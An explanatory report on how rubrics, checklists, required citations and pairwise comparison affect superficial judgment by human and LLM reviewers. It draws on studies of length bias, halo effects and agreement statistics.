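# Rubrics, checklists and required evidence as defenses against superficial judgment

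## Why reviewers judge by appearance, and four ways to prevent it

Reviewers judge work before other people rely on it. Editors review manuscripts, teachers grade essays, programmers read one another's code, and senior lawyers check junior lawyers' memos. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of this work. AI developers use them as "judges" to score or compare the outputs of other models, and use many of those scores in training.

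Human and LLM reviewers are both prone to superficial judgment, which means basing a verdict on features that are easy to see, such as length or formatting, instead of on whether the work is right. An author can supply these surface features without the quality they usually signal. Much reviewing is holistic judgment, in which the reviewer gives one overall verdict without scoring separate criteria. Four review designs replace that single verdict with narrower questions: itemized rubrics and checklists, required citations, tests that can be run, and arguments broken into stated claims.

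### The cost of checking

Checking whether a claim is true takes time, and often knowledge that the reviewer lacks, while length, fluent prose, tidy formatting and a confident tone are visible at once. These features are often real evidence of quality. In the pairs of legal outputs that lawyers compared for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the better one 99.3% of the time. A follow-up that reversed the lengths is consistent with the lawyers having chosen by length itself. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar link in three preprint archives. Among papers written without LLM help, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue.

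Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes to check a research memo with 40 factual claims, each with a citation, and the script that produced its analysis. Checking a claim against its source takes 4 minutes, so checking all 40 would take 160 minutes, not counting the script. The reviewer has time for about 7. If 4 of the 40 claims are false and the reviewer picks 7 at random, there is a 45% chance of missing all the false ones. If only one claim is false, the chance of missing it is above 80%. By contrast, the reviewer can see in less than a minute that the memo is long, well organized and full of citations.

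Translation offers real figures. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators who spent a median of 6.31 minutes on a segment of text marked 4.66 errors in it on average, while annotators in a standard evaluation spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. The slower group also had better qualifications, so the comparison does not isolate time. A third group, with strong qualifications but nearly the same procedure as the fast group, took 2.46 minutes and marked 3.34 errors. Knowledge and time seem to go together here: people who know what to look for also look for longer. (The counts are of errors marked, which need not all be real errors.)

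Extra time does little to help a reviewer who cannot follow the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates an LLM's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose participants who were unlikely to be able to solve the problems, and half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them. People who also saw explanations arguing that the answers were correct accepted 66.0%, and the additional answers they accepted included both right and wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

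In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people were less accurate when checking answers that required synthesis, such as a study's main finding, than when checking short facts, such as its location. Supporting information written by an LLM made them accept more of the synthesized answers and judge them less accurately, but had no such effect on the short facts.

### An experiment with invented citations

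Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested how far LLM judges follow appearance when they have no special instructions. Each judge saw a factual question with a right answer and a wrong one. The experimenters had an LLM add fabricated citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer, and left the right answer plain. Across 500 such pairs, where guessing would score 50%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B 51.0%.

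Yin and colleagues give no scores for unembellished answers, so some of these errors may come from ignorance of the facts, but probably not most of them. In a companion test with questions from the same collection, the wrong answers had an assertive tone and the right ones a hesitant tone, and the same judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%. All three also scored above 91% when wrong solutions to math problems had professional formatting. So the feature that misled these judges badly was the one that looks like evidence, which is a problem for any review design that relies on requiring evidence.

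A prompt that warned the judges about cues of authority raised the three scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. Asking Claude to critique its own verdict helped less. Claude typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labeled the verdict unbiased. Reading a judge's reasons is also a poor safeguard. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), LLM judges rarely mentioned the irrelevant cue that had changed their verdict.

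Padding can raise the ratings human experts give. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial with 458 reviewers and senior reviewers from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. They padded ten real paper reviews with repeated summaries and other filler, increasing the average length from 268 to 755 words. On a 7-point scale, evaluators rated the originals 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29.

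The evaluators also scored four separate criteria, including whether the review supported its judgments, and the padded versions scored higher on all four. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found a similar effect in LLM reviewers. All six gave the same papers higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence after the papers were rewritten in a more confident tone. Naming the criteria is therefore not enough to prevent superficial judgment, because a reviewer can score each criterion by appearance too.

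### Four replacements for "is this good?"

**Rubrics and checklists.** A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. A checklist is a list of yes-or-no items. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. The reviewer now asks whether the output meets each criterion. For the memo, one criterion might be that every percentage comes with a sample size. This takes effort first from the rubric's author, who must work out what good work must contain, and then from the verifier, the person, model or program that decides whether the output meets each criterion.

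**Required citations.** The reviewer checks whether each source supports its claim. The author has to find the source, and the reviewer has to open it and read the passage. In the memo example, checking a claim takes 4 minutes when the author has already found the source. If the reviewer opens none of the 40 sources, the citations are only a surface feature.

**Tests that can be run.** The reviewer can check whether the memo's script runs and produces the numbers in the text. Someone has to write the test and prepare the data, but a computer can then repeat the check with almost no extra work. Someone who understands the analysis still has to judge whether the script performs the right one.

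The author, or a model, **breaks the argument into atomic claims**, which are statements small enough to check as true or false by themselves. The reviewer then asks whether each claim is true and whether the conclusion follows from it. Because the claims are already laid out, a reviewer with 30 minutes can use that time to check the 7 that the conclusion depends on most.

### Agreement is not accuracy

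Agreement is how closely reviewers' verdicts match one another. Accuracy is how closely those verdicts match an independent standard of correctness or quality. Researchers often report agreement because it needs no answer key, but it can't replace accuracy, as another invented case shows. Two reviewers give each of five memos a score out of 10, based only on length, and pass any memo that scores 7 or more. Each memo makes 40 claims and deserves to pass if at least 35 are correct.

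| Memo | Pages | Correct claims | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Their verdict | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 39 | 5 | 5 | fail | pass |
| B | 5 | 37 | 6 | 6 | fail | pass |
| C | 6 | 34 | 7 | 7 | pass | fail |
| D | 8 | 30 | 8 | 8 | pass | fail |
| E | 10 | 26 | 9 | 9 | pass | fail |

The reviewers agree with each other on every memo, but all their verdicts are wrong. C, D and E are false passes, meaning that they pass the check without the required substance. A and B are false rejections because they have the substance but fail. The false-pass rate is the number of false passes divided by the number of cases that lack the substance, which here is 3 out of 3.

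Whether the supporting explanation looks helpful depends on the denominator. Palod and colleagues divide by the number of answers that people accepted, and the share of those that were wrong fell from 47.3% to 43.9% with the explanation. But the false-pass rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, rose from about 54% to about 58% (arithmetic from their figures). The first share fell because the explanation raised acceptance of right answers even more than acceptance of wrong ones.

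Studies of review use several statistics for agreement, and a harsh reviewer affects each one differently. Suppose Reviewer 2 scores every memo two points lower than Reviewer 1 does.

- **Rank correlation** measures whether two sets of scores put the works in the same order. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). The harsher scores leave the order alone, so it stays at 1. Between either reviewer's scores and the number of correct claims, it is −1.
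- **The intraclass correlation (ICC)** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works, as opposed to differences between reviewers and noise. In its absolute-agreement form it penalizes harshness, and it falls to 0.56.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. The average squared gap between the two scores for one memo is 4, and between any two of the ten scores it is 6.67, so alpha is 1 − 4/6.67, or 0.40. The correction for chance matters most when nearly everything passes. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of works at random will agree on 82% of them, yet alpha will be close to 0.

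*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) shows how much measured agreement between judges can depend on the statistic. Three LLM judges scored writing by 32 models. The rank correlation between judges was 0.99 for the models' average scores, because averaging over many outputs hid most of the disagreement. On individual outputs, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores fit a straight line, was only 0.72, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.67.

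One of those outputs was a pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and missed that a 2021 policy had banned the business. When Song and colleagues made the judges recall relevant knowledge before scoring, two of them caught the problem and lowered their scores to 6.5 and 3.7, while the third still gave it 9.9, so agreement fell. This is only one case, and the study has no human verdicts to compare with, so its broader claim that the judges' consensus rests on surface features is an inference.

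Adding reviewers does not reliably help either, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the weak results of majority voting among LLM judges to errors that are not independent.

### Untargeted and adapted work

It takes separate evidence to show that a review design improves judgment of untargeted work, which is written without regard to the design, and of adapted work, which comes from authors or models selected or trained to pass the review. A surface feature that is a decent guide to the quality of untargeted work can be useless for judging adapted work.

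*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) illustrates why reviewers judge by appearance. The judges in that study were models that chose between two answers about an image, and they tended to prefer the more informative one. In the original data that answer was wrong in 32% of cases, and the judges scored above 65%. When the experimenters rebalanced the data so that it was wrong in half of the cases, the same judges scored only slightly above chance. Authors who learn to supply informative-looking answers could also increase the share of cases in which the more informative answer is wrong, and so could developers who train a model to raise its score on a rubric.

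Something like this has already happened outside the laboratory, as LLMs made good writing easy to produce. Kusumegi and colleagues found that the link between complex prose and publication reversed in LLM-assisted preprints, where papers with more complex prose were less likely to appear in a peer-reviewed venue. Their data are observational, and their method for detecting LLM use is imperfect.

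Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before LLMs spread, tailoring a proposal to the job was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Employers therefore valued tailoring, and a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion.

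Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used data from the same platform in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, so theirs is not an independent case. However, they could see who had access to the platform's AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool launched in April 2023, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks from employers fell by 51.8%. Employers instead gave more weight to workers' past records on the platform, which are harder to fake but which newcomers don't have.

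## How an itemized rubric turns an answer into a score

To score an answer with a rubric, someone writes the criteria, gives each one a weight and a set of levels, decides which level the answer reaches on each, and combines the results into a number. Every step involves choices, so two reasonable rubrics can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

### Writing the criteria

According to the guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a set of test problems for language models, a good criterion is clear about what counts as meeting it, tests exactly one thing, is measurable, and does not depend on the verdict for any other criterion. These rules can conflict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, illustrate rubric scoring with a medical criterion that requires both a standard second-line class of drug and a correct starting dose. An answer with the right drug and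 the wrong dose meets only half of the criterion, so one verifier may pass it and another may fail it. Splitting the criterion in two solves that problem, but the new criteria are not independent, because a dose can only be correct for a particular drug. An answer that names the wrong drug may therefore lose points twice.

Criteria can also be general or task-specific. "The essay is well organized" fits any essay, while "the answer recommends a thiazide diuretic" fits one question. Task-specific criteria take experts a lot of work to write. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a set of 65 questions about AI research for which experienced researchers wrote 931 criteria, about 14 per question. But task-specific criteria contain some of the experts' knowledge, so a verifier who knows little medicine can still see whether the answer recommends the drug. With a general criterion,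 the verifier has to decide what good work looks like, which leaves more room for superficial judgment.

### Weights and levels

A criterion can be binary (met or not met), ordinal (with ordered levels, such as 1 to 5) or nominal (with categories that have no order). Binary verdicts are simple but discard differences of degree. If a criterion requires a sample size for every percentage in a memo, a memo that omits one sample size gets the same failing verdict as a memo that omits all of them.

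Ordered levels keep that difference, but they may make it harder for verifiers to choose the right level. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 artificial chatbot conversations, it matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only binary criterion. On the four ordinal criteria, it matched 38% to 58% of the time and was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Because the test had only one binary criterion, the gap could be due to either that criterion's subject or its format.

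Another criterion in that test was reply length. The judge caught 70% of the replies labeled too brief but only 14% of those labeled too wordy, so adding a criterion about padding doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice padding.

In a later study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch tested three LLM judges on one set of chatbot replies with graded criteria. The judges matched the human label 39.2%, 46.8% and 54.6% of the time, while a fixed guess that ignored the replies matched it 60.0% of the time. The human raters had worked from different instructions, which may account for some of the judges' errors.

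Each criterion's weight reflects how much it matters, but rubric authors often don't record why they chose it. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one element above another.

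A criterion's real influence can also differ from its stated weight. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examines a Korean essay rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points. An essay gets all 10 points for spelling if errors stay below 1% of its words, and every LLM essay did. Those points can't distinguish between the LLM essays, but they can still put an LLM essay ahead of a student essay that has better ideas and more spelling mistakes.

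### The halo effect and separate scoring

A reviewer who likes an essay overall may give it high marks for grammar, structure and evidence without checking each one. Psychologists have documented this tendency, called the halo effect, in human raters since 1920. If the effect is strong enough, all the scores on a rubric with 16 criteria reflect only the reviewer's overall impression.

Correlated marks alone don't prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on everything. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore used a statistical model to predict each mark from the essay's quality, the criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity, then examined the prediction errors. If a judge marks an essay higher than predicted on one criterion and tends to do the same on the others, that is evidence of a halo effect. Across 12 LLM judges and 977 Brazilian practice essays,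 the average correlation between these errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, depending on the judge.

The usual remedy is to send each criterion to the model in a separate call. The judge still reads the whole essay and can still form an overall impression, but it doesn't see its verdicts on the other criteria. When Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper judges, in an exploratory addition to the original plan, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Another late addition compared LLM judges with trained human raters on the same essays and found no credible evidence that the LLMs had a larger halo effect. The estimates changed a lot with the calibration method, so Sunkavalli treats that question as open.

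Reducing the halo effect does not necessarily improve verdicts. In their study of decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch ran LLM judges on nine sets of human-labeled work, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in a single call. Their main conclusions were the same with both methods. On graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels in both cases.

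### Combining the verdicts

The usual formula is a weighted sum divided by the highest sum an answer could reach:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / W₊

Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. For a graded criterion, vᵢ can be a fraction. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so meeting it lowers the score. If a rubric contains only faults, W₊ is zero, so Rao and Callison-Burch start the score at 1 and subtract each fault's share of the total penalty. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a simpler version without negative weights, in which the weights add up to 1, so no division is needed.

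A rubric might have three presence criteria, which give credit when the answer contains particular content, and one absence criterion, which gives credit when the answer makes no false claim. A sound answer might meet only the two most important presence criteria and make no false claim, while a padded answer meets all three but makes a false claim.

| Criterion | Weight | Sound answer | Padded answer |
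|---|---|---|---|
| Main point present | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Supporting point present | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra detail present | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No false claim | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **12/14 = 0.86** | **10/14 = 0.71** |
| Score without the absence criterion | | 8/10 = 0.80 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Score with a penalty of −4 for a false claim | | 8/10 = 0.80 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

Without the absence criterion, the ranking reverses and the answer with the false claim gets a perfect score. This matters because the rubrics that developers use for training contain mostly presence criteria.

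The padded answer gains 2 points from its extra detail, so the sound answer scores higher only if the absence criterion is worth more than 2 points. The verifier must also detect the false claim, which is probably the hardest of the four checks. If the verifier misses it, the padded answer scores 14/14. Because the criterion is binary, an answer with ten false claims loses the same 4 points as an answer with one.

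A rubric can apply a 4-point penalty to an answer that contains false claims, or it can use an absence criterion, which awards 4 points to an answer that contains none. Both methods always rank answers to the same question in the same order. But a blank answer, which contains no false claims, scores 4/14, or 0.29, under the absence criterion and 0 under the penalty.

Penalties can also push a score below zero. An answer to this question that had only the extra detail and a false claim would score −0.2. Descriptions of HealthBench differ on how to handle negative scores. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), single conversations can have negative scores, and only the average over all conversations has a floor of zero. The procedure in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero. Two answers that score −0.2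 and 0.6 would average 0.2 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second, so the second rule hides part of the harm in the worse answer.

The formula does not correct for a harsh verifier either. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all used the official Brazilian rubric, and their scores correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Yet the most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the harshest judge's on a 1,000-point scale. Replacing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points on average.

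Such gaps matter when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human scores but failed under one of the harsher judges. Sunkavalli then adjusted that judge's scores by their average gap from the human scores on 100 essays. This reduced wrongly failed essays to 10% of the total but raised wrongly passed essays from 1% to 16%.

### Which edits bring model graders closer to people

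Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several of these choices with two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The models graded student essays on four or five criteria each and used a list of yes-or-no questions to judge whether chatbot answers had followed instructions. The human raters had used the original rubrics, while the models received different versions.

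The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that the human and the model put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The essay figures below are averages calculated from the published results for 13 combinations of essay topic and criterion.

| Task and grader | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, plus context and three examples |
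|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

For GPT-4o's essay grading, the gain came from the context and examples, and separate calls made almost no difference on average. For Llama it was the other way around. The gains on essays are modest, since a rise from 0.55 to 0.60 means the model orders about 80% of pairs as the human did, up from about 77%.

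Asking each question in a separate call made a much larger difference to the yes-or-no questions. When the graders answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily toward "yes." Examples helped little here, perhaps because their questions differed from the ones the model had to answer.

More sample essays did not always improve agreement. The original rubrics for an overall essay score came with 10 to 18 samples. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on a topic where the samples included explanations of their scores, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on a topic where they did not. The explanations may matter more than the number of samples, but three essay topics are too few to be sure.

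Breaking a judgment into criteria did not reliably increase agreement. On the instruction-following task, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.536 when it gave an overall rating and 0.464 when it answered separate questions. However, the overall rating had five levels and each question had two possible answers, so these figures are not fully comparable.

Other studies also found mixed results. In the chemistry grading test in *Autorubric*, adding five examples raised accuracy on 819 decisions from 78.0% to 80.7%. It corrected 54 decisions but introduced 32 new errors. In the chatbot test, Rao and Callison-Burch found that removing the examples lowered accuracy for two models and raised it for a third. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested 27 prompts with varying rubric detail and scoring methods on 146 assignments from three British universities. Agreement with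 the human marks depended on the model, the prompt and the university.

Developers therefore have to test a rubric with their own judge and their own material. Agreement with human graders also does not show whether itemized scores are more accurate than simpler verdicts, a question JudgmentBench addresses for legal work.

### The value of an official answer

A verifier with a reference answer can compare a submitted answer with it instead of solving the problem. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much this matters by removing parts of the rubric. Two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and also served as the judges. They graded the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither.

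Removing the criteria and levels made almost no difference. The judges' agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. When Lin also removed the official answer, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

The loss varied by question. The judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the answers' scores shrank to about a third. Reasoning effort, which had made little difference to the judges' scores before, now helped. This suggests that much of a rubric's benefit comes from sparing the judge the work of finding the right answer.

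No human graders took part, so the experiment measures agreement between models and cannot show that their scores were right. The tests that removed parts of the rubric covered only twelve questions, and the judges graded each answer once per condition. Three of those questions were writing tasks with no official answer. On the essays, the judges gave all six sets of answers nearly the same marks under every condition, and without human graders Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges failed to detect differences.

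A task-specific criterion also often states part of the official answer, so removing the criterion while keeping the answer removes little information. The result is weaker evidence about open-ended work, where no official answer exists and the criteria have to set the standard.

Lin also checked for a preference for length in a larger set of 24 questions. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher. But one model wrote more than twice as much as the other, and their average scores were almost equal (0.875 for the model that wrote more and 0.868 for the other). Lin attributes the higher scores within a question to longer answers covering more of the criteria. Neither model had learned to write for these rubrics, so these results are evidence only about answers that weren't tailored to them.

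### How the rubric's own wording sways the verdict

A verdict should depend on the answer and the criterion together. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an LLM judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the criterion alone, without the answer or the conversation. It reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%. Criteria that the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and contained more words such as "fail" and "not."

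This could happen even with a sound judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a classifier can learn which ones. To rule out that explanation, the experimenters kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge's verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would produce the right change in 25% of pairs.

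They then kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those by another. These low figures may overstate the problem, because in most of the remaining cases the judge marked both versions as unmet, which can be correct. If one version is "advises seeing a doctor" and the other is "advises against seeing a doctor," an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both. The judge was also a small 7-billion-parameter model, far weaker than current leading models.

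The numbering of a scale also affects scores, including those from stronger judges. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on a rating scale, so that 1 instead of 5 meant "excellent", and left the descriptions of the levels unchanged. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same verdict as before once the scores are converted back.

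Judges sometimes change their scores even when the prompt stays the same, so the experimenters also had each judge repeat the original test. On a collection of summaries, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the test, but 80.8% of the time when the numbers ran the other way. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agreement fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. Reversing the numbers lowered agreement below the repeat level in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of them.

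Averaging the scores from both directions improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, but never by more than 0.04 on Kendall's tau. It also doubles the number of calls. On the summaries, most judges were least affected when rating consistency, which they could check against the source text, and most affected when rating coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they have something external to check against. That would fit Lin's finding about official answers, but it doesn't explain every case. On another benchmark, safety ratings were among the most affected even though their criteria were fairly explicit.

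## Whether rubrics make scores more accurate

To find out whether a rubric makes scores more accurate, researchers need works whose quality they know by some means other than the rubric. Quality is easy to establish when a question has one right answer, but hard to establish for work such as a legal memo. Even the outcome of a case is a poor guide to the quality of a brief, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as works they deliberately made better or worse, expert ratings, or the experience of the person who did the work. Any of these can be wrong, so rubric scores that differ from them may still be accurate.

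The main alternatives to a rubric are holistic judgment and comparative judgment, in which the reviewer picks the better of two works. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a ranking. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each work a strength and assumes that a work with strength a beats a work with strength b with this probability:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

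It then finds the strengths that best fit the choices. Two works of equal strength each win half the time, and a work whose strength is 0.7 higher than the other's wins about 67% of the time. The case for comparison goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they rate one thing alone.

### Lawyers with a rubric and without one

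*JudgmentBench* compares the two methods on 30 tasks of the kind large US law firms handle, such as drafting a closing checklist or answering a motion. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, supplied the tasks and their rubrics. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, and other experts reviewed them. The rubrics have 2 to 26 criteria each, and they deduct points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material as well as awarding them.

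The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality, prompting it to make six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, all "excellent", all "good" or all "intermediate". A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers. They were also fairly small. GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer over the intermediate one in 67 of 100. Other ways of producing the answers gave clearer differences, but the experimenters rejected them to keep the comparisons from being too easy.

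The 51 lawyers who took part had a median of 10 years of experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The method alternated from one task to the next. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the lawyer favored the higher-level answer (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
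| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all lawyers' judgments on a task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The gap looks much larger in the second row than in the first because pooling judgments magnifies small differences. On average, 17 lawyers compared any two levels on a given task. The majority of 17 independent judgments will be right about 93% of the time if each has a 67% chance of being right, but only about 64% of the time if each has a 54% chance. A client who asks one lawyer should therefore expect a gap close to the first row's 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

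Harsh grading doesn't explain the rubric's poor result, because each lawyer scored answers at all three levels of a task and a harsh one would have marked all three down. The scores on single criteria are more informative, because answers from different levels tied in about three-quarters of comparisons. Even when an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer had more points on a criterion in only 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%.

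Of 84 criteria analyzed from five of the rubrics, 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those matched completeness. A presence criterion gives the same credit whether an answer covers a point in one sentence or works through it carefully. If answers at all three levels mentioned most of the same points, such a rubric would have done little to separate them.

All eight LLM judges in the study also did better with comparison than with rubric scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of its comparisons, against 46.5% with the rubric. Deductions seem to have caused GPT-5.4's poor rubric results. From the lowest level to the highest, it gave more positive points (averages of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0), which left net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, it ranked excellent above intermediate on 83% of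 tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

If GPT-5.4 was deducting points for real errors, the "excellent" answers may have been no better overall than the others, and the rubric's similar scores would be accurate. The intended order is based on what the experimenters asked the model to write, and the answers may not have matched those instructions.

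### When the lower-level answer was longer

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. The longer answer was almost always the higher-level one, so a lawyer who always chose it would have matched the intended order nearly every time. The lawyers matched it 66.9% of the time, so they were not following length alone. They were also not noticeably more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was bigger.

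Still, surface features predicted their choices to some extent. A statistical model that used only seven such features, including word count and the number of headings, scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To test the effect of length directly, the experimenters asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had Claude write a new version of the lower-level answer, with a target length that reversed the difference. For example, if the old version was 400 words shorter than the excellent answer, the target for the new one was 400 words longer. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs before the change and 43.7% after it.

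A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that goes with everything else, Q. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and leaves Q alone:

- before: 70.3 = 50 + Q + L
- after: 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 94%.

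The same model implies that the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer in 57.0% of pairs if the answers had been equally long, which is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the rubric figure covers all three pairs of levels and comes from answers of unequal length. The follow-up collected no rubric scores, so it does not show how the rubric would have done on the reversed pairs.

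Comparative judgment may be the superficial method. Lawyers who spend less than two minutes on a pair of legal documents may well use length as a shortcut, and the rubric at least made them look for particular content. A strong preference for length could also explain the high scores of some LLM judges, since ranking by length would match the intended order very well.

But a lawyer who prefers a longer memo may be responding to its analysis, since a memo that covers more exceptions and competing interpretations will usually be longer. Making the lower-level answer much longer may also have added enough useful analysis that it was no longer the worse answer. On this reading, the rubric is the superficial method, because it gives credit for mentioning a point regardless of how well the answer handles it.

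The experiment doesn't show which of these readings is correct, because no one established the quality of each answer independently of the instruction that produced it. A better test would use answers of equal length, some with planted legal errors.

The results by experience are just as hard to interpret. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice chose the higher-level answer in 74.3% of comparisons, while the group with 20 years or more, which had only seven lawyers, chose it in 55.7%. Perhaps the most experienced lawyers were either less impressed by length or worse at noticing the differences the experimenters had built in.

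### Checklists where people agree on the answer

The evidence is clearer when one answer is plainly better. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, gave eight LLM judges checklists that GPT-4o had written for each question. An item might ask whether the answer gives the height of Mount Everest as 8,849 meters. The researchers tried six ways of generating the checklists, which differed in length and specificity.

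One of the two tests used LLMBar, a collection of 885 pairs of answers. Human annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on which answer was better, and some of the pairs were designed to mislead LLM judges. Six of the eight judges were more accurate with every type of checklist than with none.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using checklists selectively. Each judge first compared a pair ten times without a checklist, then used one only if its verdicts conflicted. This produced a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. No single method of generating checklists was best for every judge.

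In the other test, which used 250 answers that three experts had scored from 1 to 5, selective use did not significantly improve results in any of the 48 combinations. For half of the judges, agreement with the experts was lower with the plainest type of checklist than with no checklist.

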